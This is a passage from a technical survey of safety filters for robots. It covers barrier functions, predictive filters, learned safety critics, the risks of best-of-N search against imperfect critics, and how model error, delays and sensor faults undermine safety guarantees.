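In tests of about a minute each on the real humanoid, the filter reduced violations from 10.04 to 0.80 per second. Torque-limit violations accounted for nearly all of the drop, falling from 8.97 per second to none, while joint-speed violations fell only from 1.05 to 0.80. In simulation, where the model matched the robot, the filter removed every violation. The mass in the manufacturer's model of the real robot was off by more than 8 kg, and the researchers could only partly correct the model.

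Engineers also have to decide what "closest" means. Muraccioli and colleagues compared staying close to the policy's torques with staying close to the accelerations those torques would produce. The second option relies more on the model. It had a modest advantage in simulation, but this almost disappeared on the real humanoid, where joint-speed violations rose to 1.32 per second.

In simulated fast walking, all 200 unfiltered trials ended when the robot violated a joint or collision limit, after a median of 2.59 seconds. With the filter, which had no constraint on balance, the robot violated no limits and lasted about 3 seconds, but it fell over every time.

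### Planning a short trajectory

A barrier function has to be found before the machine runs. A predictive filter instead searches for a safe plan at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, choose a sequence of N actions, a₀ to a_(N−1), by solving

minimise ‖a_π − a₀‖

subject to these conditions:

- the plan starts at the current state and follows the model
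- every state and action in the plan stays within its limits
- the final state lies in a terminal safe set

The machine executes only the plan's first action, a₀, and the filter plans again at the next step. If a safe plan can start with the policy's action, a₀ equals that action.

If the solver finds no plan of length N, the filter searches for one of length N − 1, which must exist if the model is exact, because the remaining steps of the previous plan form one. It can keep shortening the plan until the machine reaches the terminal set, where a simple controller takes over. The induction is the same as in switching, but the filter computes a new backup manoeuvre at each step, so it could find a swerve around a narrow obstacle that a filter with a braking-only backup misses.

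The objective counts only the change to the first action, so a predictive filter can still act late. At the car's second step, where the switching filter brakes at 5 m/s², a predictive filter with a long enough horizon would brake at about 1.05 m/s². This leaves no margin, so the car has to brake fully from the next step on.

To allow for model error, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits progressively over the plan. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185. With their settings, the limits were about 38 percent tighter by the end of a 20-step plan. The filter also kept the plan to regions where the learned model was reliable. After eight episodes, or about 30 seconds of experience, the pendulum reached the top without breaking a limit. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

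If the real error is larger than the design allows, even a shortened plan may not exist. In *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), Wabersich and Zeilinger add a recovery problem for this case. It permits but penalises constraint violations, so it always has a solution, and it steers the system back towards states where the original filter works.

Planning a safer action takes time, and a rough plan can be better than a late one. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) filters the foot placements of a four-legged robot walking among obstacles. The filter simulates the whole robot several footsteps ahead and searches for safer placements if it predicts a collision. It plans three times a second, while the walking policy runs 50 times a second and keeps the robot stable in the meantime.

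In simulation, this caused fewer collisions than barrier-function and reachability filters that used a simplified model of the robot. Doubling the search from three rounds to six raised the time per plan from 259 to 639 milliseconds with the best search method. Violations in the plans fell from 9.1 to 6.5 per episode, but time steps in contact with an obstacle rose from 28.6 to 45.8 because the robot had moved on by the time the plans were ready.

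All runs on the real robot succeeded, and planning took about 200 to 400 milliseconds. The method has no formal guarantee, because it penalises collisions instead of forbidding them and its search can miss a safe plan. It also assumes that the positions of all obstacles are known.

### Comparing the four methods

| Method | What it needs | Work at each step | Smoothness | If it finds no safe action |
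|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Safe actions for each state, and the policy's probabilities | Table lookup | Jumps between listed actions | Uses a default policy |
| Switching | Safe set or simulator, and a backup policy | Lookup or one simulation | Abrupt | Uses the backup policy it checked one step earlier |
| Projection | Barrier function, and a model linear in the action | Small quadratic program | Gradual if α is low | Needs a separate fallback |
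| Predictive filter | Model that stays accurate over the whole plan, and a terminal set | Trajectory optimisation | Depends on the objective and horizon | Follows the rest of its last plan |

Projection is the weakest method in the last column because, with many constraints, its quadratic program can have no solution. On uneven ground, this happened to the simulated humanoid in about 5 percent of cases with the torque version and 11 percent with the acceleration version. Muraccioli and colleagues tried damping the joints until a solution returned, and also tried using the policy's own command with capped torques. Neither fallback significantly changed how long the robot lasted, and neither has the filter's guarantee.

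Hsu and colleagues point out that the value function V from a Hamilton-Jacobi calculation is a valid barrier function wherever it is smooth. A team that has already computed V for a switching filter can therefore also use it for projection. This keeps the largest safe set and lets the team choose α to make the interventions more gradual.

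## Using a learned certificate at run time

The certificates so far have been functions of a few measured quantities, such as a car's speed and its distance from a wall. A few such quantities can't describe a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets. The robot observes the scene through cameras, and nobody has usable equations for a soft bag and its contents. A person can easily see in a picture that sweets have spilled, but would struggle to define a spill in coordinates. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a filter for this task. It represents the state with 256 × 384 numbers, or about 98,000, which is far too many for a grid.

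Engineers who have a model but too many variables to compute a certificate on a grid can sometimes avoid learning one. *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) approximates a barrier function at run time by simulating a chosen policy under sampled disturbances, and reports tests on a real quadcopter. This method still needs a model, which for the bag of sweets has to come from data.

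Nakamura and colleagues first train a world model. Its encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state, and its predictor estimates the next latent state from the current one and an action. They then train a classifier to recognise latent states in which sweets have spilled. The data were 1,300 recorded trajectories: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of lifting the bag without a spill and 150 of lifting it and spilling sweets.

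### Training a safety critic

The classifier detects a spill only once it is visible. To act earlier, the filter needs a safety critic, a neural network Q(s, a) that estimates the smallest margin the system will ever have if it takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible. The highest Q(s, a) over all actions approximates the Hamilton-Jacobi value V(s), and the backup policy takes the action with that highest value.

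In ordinary reinforcement learning, a critic estimates a sum of future rewards, which can rank a path that crashes above one that doesn't. Suppose the margins along one path are 3, 1, −1 and 4 metres, while another path stays at 1 metre for all four steps. The first path has the higher total, 7 against 4, but it includes a collision. Comparing the smallest margins, −1 and 1, correctly ranks the second path higher.

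Training uses many examples of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. With g(s) for the current margin, each example gives a target:

target = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and this target. Over many updates, low values spread backwards from failures to the actions that led to them, as they do on a grid. In the latent filter, g is the classifier's output and the predictor supplies s′, so training the critic doesn't require the robot to spill more sweets.

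The constant γ is slightly below 1, which makes exact updates converge to a single solution but also makes the critic give less weight to distant failures. Suppose g is +1 until an unavoidable failure k steps ahead, where it drops to −1 and stays there. The formula then gives a value of 1 − 2γᵏ. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses γ = 0.98. At that setting, the value is positive when the failure is at least 35 steps away, so even a perfectly trained critic would classify the state as safe.

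This is one reason to require a score somewhat above zero. Nakamura and colleagues use a threshold of 0.3 on their real robot to allow for numerical errors and delays.

A critic can also support projection, which requires both the value and its slope. In *Deep QP Safety Filter*, Kim and Kim (2026) train a separate network for each, without a model of the machine.

### Testing the filter on a bag of sweets

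Nakamura and colleagues first checked their method on a simulated car with three state variables, whose safe states can be computed on a grid. The image-based critic wrongly marked 0.3 percent of states as safe and 2.1 percent as unsafe.

They then simulated an arm lifting a block from between two others. With the filter, a neighbouring block fell in 20 percent of runs instead of 36 percent, and successful lifts rose from 64 to 80 percent. A critic trained to estimate the probability of failure did worse. With a strict threshold, blocks still fell in 22 percent of runs, and the robot left 70 percent of runs unfinished.

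The test on the real arm used a deliberately weak policy, trained on demonstrations of people lifting the bag by its closed end with the opening sealed so that nothing could fall out. With the bag open, this policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs and often lost about 85 percent of the contents. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15 runs, a reduction of 63.6 percent. Three of those spills were a single Skittle, and the fourth was 24 percent of the contents.

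A strong policy, trained on careful demonstrations, spilled one Skittle in 15 runs without the filter and one in 15 with it. The filter didn't hinder the policy, but there were almost no spills to prevent.

The same filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a different tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from bags of Classic and Peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar but the predictor had not learned how they move. They say their implementation has no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the critic can all be wrong.

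### Searching for an action the critic accepts

This filter tests one proposed action and switches to the backup policy if the critic rejects it. A filter with more computing time can look for another action that is safe and still useful for the task.

One way is to sample. The base policy proposes N candidates, the critic scores them, and the filter executes the most useful candidate whose score is above the threshold. The other way is to adjust the proposal in small steps. A critic is a differentiable function, so software can calculate how its score changes with the action and move the action uphill:

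a ← a + η ∂Q/∂a

Here η sets the step size. The filter stops when the critic accepts the action. If either search runs out of time, the backup policy takes over.

The car from earlier sections is 10.995 m from the wall and moving at 10.1 m/s when the policy commands an acceleration of +1 m/s². An exact critic would score each action by the spare distance left after 0.1 seconds, which is about −0.216 − 0.207a − 0.001a² metres. The command scores −0.42, so the critic rejects it. With η = 5, the first adjustment gives −0.05 m/s², which still scores −0.21. The second gives −1.08 m/s², which scores slightly above zero and is close to the 1.05 m/s² of braking that a predictive filter would choose.

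### Why a harder search can find more errors

A learned critic overrates some unsafe actions, and a search for high-scoring actions tends to find them. More searching can therefore lead to a less safe action, which could not happen with an exact critic.

Suppose that all 100 candidate actions in some state are unsafe, that the backup policy is still safe, and that the critic wrongly accepts 2 percent of unsafe actions. If the filter tests one candidate, it makes a mistake 2 percent of the time. If it tests all 100, it accepts two on average, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent, if the errors are independent. With ten candidates, the chance is 18 percent. When an unsafe candidate passes, the filter executes an unsafe action when it should have used the backup policy.

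A real critic's errors are rarely independent, because a critic that overrates one action usually overrates similar ones. This correlation can lower the risk from closely spaced samples. But it also gives gradient steps a slope to follow, which may lead them into a small region of overrated actions that random samples would usually miss.

Even when some candidates are safe, the system can still choose an unsafe one that the filter has accepted. In a toy problem from Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, 39 percent of candidates are safe and accepted, 1 percent are unsafe but accepted, and the filter rejects the rest. The system then selects the accepted candidate with the highest score on a second learned measure, which estimates usefulness. The unsafe candidates are less useful, but their scores contain five times as much random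 error, so with many candidates the highest score usually belongs to an unsafe one. Among accepted choices, 2.3 percent are unsafe with one candidate and 99.96 percent are unsafe with 8,192.

Wachi and colleagues prove that more search does harm whenever unsafe candidates dominate the extreme high scores, even if those candidates are rare overall. More search is not necessarily harmful when safe candidates dominate those scores. The same weakness affects text generation.

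### Measuring the effect on robots

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy that turns camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements. At each decision, the policy proposed up to 75 short movements in simulation. A second simulation predicted their outcomes, and the robot executed the movement with the best combined score for safety and progress. The researchers added errors to these predictions, either in the positions of objects or in how strongly the arm responded.

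With perfect predictions, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 cut the share of episodes with a safety violation from 10.3 to 4.5 percent. With the errors, the share fell only to 9.1 percent, and in some tasks searching more candidates increased violations. In the hardest tasks involving people, with an arm that responded less strongly than predicted, going from 30 to 75 candidates raised the share from 10 to 18 percent. Khattar and colleagues chose this example after seeing the results, but the increase also appeared when they ran more episodes.

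They also tried a stricter rule, which discards every candidate with a predicted violation and then picks the remaining one with the most predicted progress. On one set of recorded decisions, with errors in the object positions, this rule chose an unsafe movement 95 times when it had 5 candidates and 161 times when it had 75. Part of the increase may come from 268 decisions in which the rule discarded all of the first 5 candidates. It therefore chose nothing when it had only those 5, and a filter would have used its backup policy. With 75 candidates, the rule always found a movement to execute.

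These errors were artificial. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied the errors of a network trained on people's choices between pairs of video clips, although it scored task performance, not safety. A policy that imitated demonstrations opened a drawer in all 10 runs. A planner that started from this policy and searched hard for high scores from the network opened it in none of 20. Search with the true score, however, improved on the policy. Across the tasks they tested, harder search cut the true score by up to 76 percent, even though the networks agreed with 75 to 97 percent of the human or simulated judgments held back for testing. High accuracy on ordinary test data is therefore weak evidence of how a critic will perform under search.

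There is little other evidence for robots. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 ways of checking robot behaviour. According to Khattar and colleagues, it found that the limits of optimising against such checks remain largely unexplored.

### Limiting the search

The simplest remedy is to rely less on the top score. If a filter picks at random from the best-scoring half of the accepted candidates, the share of unsafe candidates in that half is at most double their share among all accepted candidates, for example 4 percent instead of 2. Wachi and colleagues prove a more general limit that does not depend on the number of candidates. This remedy cannot remove the unsafe candidates that the critic has already accepted.

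Bakshi and Bose calculate how much a search can lose. Let σ be the spread of the scorer's errors across N candidates. If the planner picks at random from the best k, the true gain can fall short of the predicted gain by up to

σ √(N/k − 1)

This is about 16σ for the single best of 256 candidates and about 3σ for a random choice among the best 26. How hard the planner searches is set from this result, after σ is estimated from 100 ranked pairs of candidate plans. The planner then kept 86 to 94 percent of the imitation policy's performance on two tasks, which is much safer than a hard search but still worse than not searching.

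Khattar and colleagues had more success with a rule that favours high-scoring candidates but doesn't always choose the highest. With 75 candidates, it reduced violations from 7.8 to 5.2 percent when the real arm responded more strongly than predicted, and from 9.5 to 7.2 percent when it responded less strongly. The best setting depended on the type of error, which an engineer may not know in advance.

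A learned score can instead rank the candidates without deciding which are allowed. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) score 8 or 16 candidates this way. A conventional shield then rejects any that break rules on collisions, joint limits or stopping distance, whatever their score. If none remains, the robot stops, and if necessary it backs up, plans again or asks for help.

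In 600 simulated episodes per method, combining the shield with the learned ranking raised task success by 7 percentage points over the shield alone. The gain over the learned ranking alone was 3 points, which could be due to chance. The shield is still needed, because the learned model missed 14 percent of collisions in a separate test. However, the shield only works for hazards that engineers can write down, so it can't cover the bag of sweets.

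### Verifying the network

If the critic never marks an unsafe state as safe, a harder search cannot find such an error. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) prove that small networks have this property in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*. They use a verifier to check that every state marked as safe lies outside the failure set and that the backup policy keeps the system among those states.

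Training alternates with a search for states that break these conditions. Earlier work looked for single counterexamples. Clement and colleagues use decision trees to find whole regions of counterexamples, then retrain the network on samples from those regions. When this search finds no more, an exact solver checks the entire state space and either certifies the network or returns a counterexample for further training.

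The table compares the two approaches. Coverage is the share of states marked as safe, out of those from which the backup policy avoids failure for 100 steps.

| System | State variables | Coverage, earlier method | Coverage, new method | Time, earlier method | Time, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 4 min | 2 min |
| Wheeled robot | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 97 min | 21 min |
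| Model racing car | 4 | None | 61.6% | Over 150 min | 29 min |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 139 min | 33 min |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 133 min | 29 min |

At run time, a switching filter uses the network's safe set, and the same proof by induction applies. The proof assumes that the verified model, also a neural network, exactly matches the machine's behavior under the backup policy.

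In five simulated races with randomly placed obstacles, the car crashed every time without the filter, four times with the backup policy alone and never with the filter. The filter overrode 58 percent of commands on average. It also braked whenever the predicted state fell outside the certified set, so the certificate may not fully explain the lack of crashes. The same certificate later helped a real model car avoid six obstacles on a new track.

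The networks in the table have two layers of 32 units and at most six inputs, far fewer than the 98,000 numbers that describe the bag of sweets.

### Adjusting the threshold from observed errors

Huriot and colleagues don't try to prove the critic correct. Their method, Adaptive Conformal Filtering, measures the critic's errors while the robot runs and makes the switching threshold stricter when they grow. Each step works as follows:

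1. The new observation gives a fresh target for the last action. The filter records how far the critic's score exceeded it, or zero if it didn't.
2. The filter chooses an allowance q that covers a share 1 − αₜ of the errors recorded so far.
3. It accepts the base policy's next action only if Q(s, a_π) > q + γε + (1 − γ)g(s), where ε is the lowest acceptable value for the next state. Otherwise it uses the backup policy.
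4. If the latest error was larger than its allowance, αₜ falls, which makes the next allowance larger. If not, αₜ rises slightly.

With a target error rate α of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.05, αₜ falls by 0.04 after a large error and rises by 0.01 otherwise. These changes balance when one step in five has a large error. The share of steps with a large error provably approaches α in the long run. If αₜ starts at 0.2, that share is within 1.7 percentage points of α after 1,000 steps.

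This guarantee, which Huriot and colleagues call soft, limits how often the critic is badly wrong rather than how often the robot crashes. In a simulated driving task, the car spent an average of 140.1 of 1,000 steps in states with a negative safety value when the threshold was fixed, and 19.9 when it was adaptive with α = 0.1. The car reached 5.92 goals per run without a filter, but only 1.16 with the fixed threshold and 0.80 with the adaptive one.

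The count of unsafe steps comes from the learned critic, not from collisions. The error measurement has a similar problem, because the fresh target depends partly on the critic's estimate for the next state. If the critic overrates two successive states by a similar amount, the filter may record almost no error.

### Treating uncertainty as unsafe

Errors can also enter through the world model. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car heading into a hazard that is missing from the training data. The world model predicts that the car will enter the hazard and then suddenly appear somewhere safe. A critic trained on this prediction learns to treat the hazard as harmless.

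The backup policy can learn the same mistake because it is also trained to get high scores. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) describes how a safety policy can exploit false predictions about unfamiliar actions. Switching to the backup policy may therefore offer little protection when the critic is wrong.

Seo and colleagues train several predictors on the same data. These tend to agree about familiar actions and disagree about unfamiliar ones. With u for their disagreement and ε now for the highest level allowed, the new margin is

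min{ g(z), κ(ε − u) }

where z is the latent state and κ is a positive scaling constant. If the predictors disagree too much, the margin is negative even when no failure is visible. The critic trains on this margin, so it learns to reject actions that lead towards unfamiliar situations, as well as those that lead towards known failures.

The threshold ε is set using recordings kept out of training, so that a chosen share of familiar transitions, such as 95 percent, scores below it. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but not the number of dangerous unfamiliar transitions that pass the test, because there are no examples of those to calibrate with.

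Huriot and colleagues object that the method can also keep a robot out of unfamiliar but safe places. With the M&Ms bags, it would help only if the predictors gave different forecasts of how a stiffer bag moves. Even then, it might block a gentle lift that would have spilled nothing.

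## Checking that the guarantee holds

The switching filter's proof by induction extends to any filter that meets three premises:

1. The machine starts in the safe set Ω.
2. In every state in Ω, at least one available action keeps the next state in Ω, whichever disturbance the model allows.
3. The filter always executes such an action.

If the state is in Ω at one step, a safe action exists and the filter executes it, so the next state is also in Ω. The first state is in Ω, so by induction every later state is too. Ω shares no states with the failure set, so the machine never fails.

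*Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives the same argument for a barrier function h. If every action keeps the next value of h at least γ times the current one, with γ between 0 and 1, then after t steps h is at least γᵗ times its starting value, so it stays nonnegative if it starts that way. If the car starts with a margin of h = 2 m and γ is 0.9, the margin is still at least about 0.7 m after ten steps.

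The logic is sound, but the premises can include the claim that is hardest to prove. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) criticises a recurring circular argument that assumes a safe action always exists and then concludes that the controller is safe. A function that describes a region outside the failure set is only a candidate barrier function until someone verifies that every state in the region has a safe action. Even then, the guarantee depends on facts about the real machine, most of which engineers can test.

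### Starting in the safe set

A filter can check the first premise by computing h before taking control. At 8 m from the wall and 10 m/s, h is −2 m, so no action can prevent the crash. A parked robot could stay parked when h is negative, but a moving car needs a plan for reducing the damage.

In a changing environment, the premise can fail at any time. If a pedestrian steps out 8 m ahead, the car is outside its safe set even though its controller made no error. One defence is to treat everything beyond the sensors' range as a possible obstacle. With a range of 30 m and braking at 5 m/s², the car must then stay below √(2 × 5 × 30), or about 17 m/s. This covers a stationary obstacle that comes into view at 30 m, but not a person hidden behind a parked van. To find such gaps, engineers can place obstacles in a simulator wherever one could first become visible, and record h when the car detects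 each one.

A learned filter may also start in a situation unlike its training data. Seo and colleagues check whether their predictors still disagree too much about the action the filter chose. If they do, the filter has failed to find a familiar action, and the robot halts. Halting is a better fallback for a robot arm at a table than for a car on a motorway.

### When the brakes are weaker than the model

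Suppose the switching filter assumes braking of 5 m/s², but the wet road allows only 4 m/s². The car is 12 m from the wall, moving at 10 m/s, and the policy proposes accelerating at 1 m/s². As before, the filter accepts the first action because it predicts that the car could still stop with 0.79 m to spare. It then rejects the next action and brakes fully, starting 10.995 m from the wall at 10.1 m/s.

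The car now needs 10.1²/8 = 12.75 m to stop, which is 1.76 m more than it has. Its speed at the wall is

√(10.1² − 2 × 4 × 10.995) ≈ 3.7 m/s

The filter's calculations were all correct for the model it used. At 12 m, the car was already outside the safe set for the wet road. Braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed to 2 m/s, but the filter accepted one request, which nearly doubled that speed.

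A run-time check can detect the error by comparing each predicted state with the measured one. For example, after 0.1 seconds of full braking, the speed should have dropped by 0.5 m/s but has dropped by only 0.4 m/s. Here the warning comes too late, because the error appears only when the car brakes hard. Engineers therefore also need to test the brakes on wet roads, with worn tyres and with a full load, before they choose the braking deceleration for the model.

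The usual remedy is to treat model error as a disturbance and require the filter to withstand the worst error within an assumed bound. The proof then requires only that the actual error stays within that bound. If the car's filter assumes that braking can be anywhere between 4 and 5 m/s², it starts braking early enough for either road, but it may still fail on ice, where braking can be weaker than 4 m/s². Knoedler and colleagues built a robust filter of this kind for a real quadcopter, and it performed better than the version that ignored model error.

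The effect of an inaccurate model also depends on which part of the filter uses it. Clement and colleagues use their neural model of the machine only to verify the backup policy, and test the base policy's actions with known equations of motion. Errors in the neural model therefore affect only the steps on which the backup policy acts. Clement and colleagues suggest adding a margin during verification to allow for these errors.

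### When the state estimate is wrong

The proof concerns the true state, but the filter receives an estimate. If the car's distance could be off by 0.5 m and its speed by 0.5 m/s, the filter should use the worst combination. At an estimated 12 m and 10 m/s, this gives

h = 11.5 − 10.5²/10 ≈ 0.5 m

Two small errors have used up three-quarters of the 2 m margin.

In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) tested an ordinary barrier-function filter, which makes no allowance for error in the state estimate. They simulated 1,000 quadcopter flights past an obstacle at each of several error levels. With this filter, 0.1 percent of flights ended unsafely at one level, and 17.7 percent did when the possible error was three times as large.

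One robust alternative chooses an action that is safe for every state consistent with the estimate. It had no unsafe flights, but 2 to 3 percent of its flights ran out of time. When the estimate doesn't settle which side of an obstacle the drone is on, no single steering direction works for every possible position. This filter also took 45 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.47 for the ordinary one. Rober and colleagues instead trained a network to choose the safety margin. Their filter had no unsafe flights or timeouts and took 0.57 milliseconds per step, but it has no formal guarantee.

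The researchers then tested the learned filter on a four-legged robot that underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18 percent. They also shifted the robot's position estimate sideways by 15 cm. The ordinary filter let the robot enter an obstacle's keep-out zone in three of ten runs, and the learned filter in none.

The relevant test compares the robot's estimate with an independent reference, such as the motion-capture cameras in this experiment, and counts how often the error exceeds the filter's bound. It should include the worst operating conditions. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that a vehicle navigating by camera and motion sensors accumulates position error between global positioning updates, so a test run just after an update will understate the error.

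### When the correction arrives late

The car is again on a dry road with good brakes and exact sensors, but the switching filter's commands now take 0.1 seconds to reach the brakes. The filter rejects the second request when the car is 10.995 m from the wall. The car keeps accelerating during the delay, so when the command reaches the brakes, it is 9.98 m from the wall and moving at 10.2 m/s. It needs 10.4 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 2 m/s.

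The filter should check the state in which its command will take effect. Clement and colleagues allowed for a 0.11-second steering delay on their racing car by first predicting where the commands already sent would take it. This works only if the filter uses the right delay, so engineers should measure the longest time from sensor reading to actuator movement, not the average. The occasional slow calculation may happen in the crowded scenes where the filter matters most.

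Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, show that a computation delay can void a filter's safety guarantee even when the system stays safe. In their simulation of a spacecraft approaching a target, the filter applies each answer 0.05 seconds after starting the calculation. When the filter did not account for this delay, it temporarily violated the barrier condition on which the guarantee depends, although the spacecraft stayed in the safe set throughout that run.

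Their remedy is to require an extra margin in the barrier condition. With their numbers, the margin must exceed about 0.268T + 0.001, where T is the delay in seconds, but the thrusters can supply at most 0.0163. This proof therefore works only for delays below about 0.057 seconds, and a designer with a slower computer may need to fit stronger thrusters.

Even a fast filter checks only at certain moments, and the machine keeps moving under each command until the next check. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) points out that a barrier function can become negative between two checks, and adds a margin to prevent this. A car moving at 10 m/s covers a metre in 0.1 seconds, so a filter that tests only the predicted end position could miss a thin post in between. Rerunning recorded trajectories with much smaller time steps would reveal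 such gaps.

### When no action satisfies the constraint

A projection filter may find no action that satisfies all its constraints, as happened with the humanoid on uneven ground. At 12 m from the wall and 10 m/s, the car's filter with α = 1 requires an acceleration of −4 m/s² or less. Suppose a lorry is close behind, and a second barrier function requires an acceleration of at least −2 m/s² to keep the lorry from hitting the car. Each constraint is reasonable, but no acceleration satisfies both. The quadratic program is infeasible, and the filter has no output unless its designers have provided a fallback.

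Even a single constraint can be impossible to satisfy if the actuators are weak. *V-OCBF* (2025) notes that the standard guarantees generally assume unlimited actuation. Suppose the car's software uses the correct braking limit for a wet road, 4 m/s², but its certificate still assumes 5 m/s². At a distance of 10.5 m and a speed of 10 m/s, h is 0.5 m and the constraint requires an acceleration of −4.75 m/s², which the brakes cannot supply.

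*Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an exact feasibility test for one barrier constraint with separate limits on each actuator. In principle, the test sets every actuator to the value that raises h most. If this does not satisfy the constraint, no allowed action will. With n actuators, the paper's algorithm finds the solution in at most 2n steps, so engineers can bound the computing time in advance. It also distinguishes proven solutions and proven infeasibility from cases that rounding errors leave unresolved. A filter should treat an unresolved case as a failure to find a safe action.

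This test covers one state at a time. To support the induction, engineers have to show that a solution exists at every state in the safe set under the real actuator limits. Test drives visit only a small part of that set, so a program that never failed during testing can still fail later.

### What softening the constraint gives up

Many filters avoid infeasibility by allowing violations at a price. They add a slack variable δ and solve

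minimise (a − a_π)² + λδ² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh − δ and δ ≥ 0

where λ sets the penalty. The program now has a solution, because δ can be as large as necessary. But according to *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the filter does not enforce the strict certificate on any step where the slack is positive.

The softened filter can give up safety even when it doesn't have to. On a dry road at 12 m and 10 m/s, the car can meet the original limit of −4 m/s². With slack, the constraint becomes a ≤ −4 + δ/2. If the policy asks for +1 m/s², the filter chooses a compromise:

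| Penalty λ | Acceleration chosen | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.5 m/s² | 5 m/s |
| 1 | −3 m/s² | 2 m/s |
| 10 | −3.88 m/s² | 0.24 m/s |
| No slack allowed | −4 m/s² | 0 |

*Power System CBFs* (2026) derives this split between action and slack for electricity grids and shows that it approaches the strict solution as the penalty on slack grows. A safer design solves the strict problem first and adds slack only if that problem has no solution.

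A larger penalty cannot help when the actuators are the limit. In the wet-road example at 10.5 m, even full braking at 4 m/s² leaves a slack of 1.5 m/s for any value of λ. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) makes the same point about robots with limited deceleration.

If engineers can prove that the slack never exceeds some value D, a weaker guarantee still holds. The certificate cannot fall below −D/α, so the machine stays in a larger set than intended. As the car brakes at 4 m/s² from 10.5 m, the required slack peaks at 2.4 m/s, so the bound is −2.4 m. The car actually stops 2 m beyond the wall's position. If the filter had measured distances to an imaginary wall 2.4 m in front of the real one, the car would have stopped 0.4 m short of the real wall. Without a proven bound on the slack, engineers do not know how far forward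 to place the imaginary wall.

### Hazards outside the specification

The proof shows only that the machine stays out of the failure set. It does not cover hazards that the specification omits, such as the humanoid's falls in the earlier experiment.

A similar gap arises when the specification includes obstacles but the sensors miss one. The robot filters in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* use a network that can only subtract from the measured clearance to obstacles, so even when the network is wrong, its predicted safe set never includes an obstacle on the robot's map. The set can still include an obstacle missing from the map, such as a glass door the sensors didn't detect.

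Engineers can look for missing hazards by searching test records and incident reports for harm that occurred while h was positive. Each case points to a missing constraint or to a fault in the model or measurements. Engineers also need a separate check that the machine is within its intended conditions, because h may look normal on ice or in fog.

### Sensors shared with the policy

A filter offers little protection against a fault that gives it and the policy the same wrong information. If both use one camera and it fails to show the wall, the policy accelerates and the filter calculates that there is plenty of room. In the four-legged robot experiment, the walking command and the filter relied on the same drifting position estimate.

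Suppose the policy misjudges one obstacle in 1,000, and the filter independently misses one in 1,000. Both should then fail on about one obstacle in a million. But if a tenth of the policy's mistakes come from a camera fault that also makes the filter miss the obstacle, both fail on about one in 10,000, even though the filter would still score very well when tested separately.

*Physical AI* (2026) warns that shared failures in sensing, models or timing can invalidate both the decision to allow an action and the fallback, and recommends testing safeguards together as well as individually. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of risks in learned predictors, raises the similar concern that a model that both proposes and evaluates actions can make the same mistake in both steps.

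The direct test is fault injection, in which engineers cover the camera, freeze its last image or shift its position estimate, then check whether the filter detects the fault. A separate distance sensor would help the car handle such faults, but a second program that analyses the same images would help only with errors in the first program.

### Absolute, probable and average safety

Under an absolute guarantee, the machine never fails while disturbances stay within stated bounds. The guarantee needs no probabilities, but someone still has to estimate how often disturbances exceed the bounds. If a drone's guarantee covers winds up to 15 m/s, and one flight in 1,000 meets a stronger gust, the drone could crash as often as once in 1,000 flights without violating the guarantee.

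Hess and colleagues show how a safety filter fits into an industrial risk assessment. They multiply the rate of hazardous behaviour by three probabilities: that the behaviour leads to a critical event, that the system cannot control the event, and that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm. A perfect filter makes loss of control impossible, which reduces the product to zero. They call this an idealisation because, with real models and measurements, a filter can only make loss of control less likely.

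A high-probability guarantee limits the chance of failure over a stated period. *Dynamic Safety Under Uncertainty* (Cosner, 2025) develops such guarantees for disturbances with no fixed upper limit. They are also less conservative than guarantees that cover every worst case, but they require information about how likely the disturbances are.

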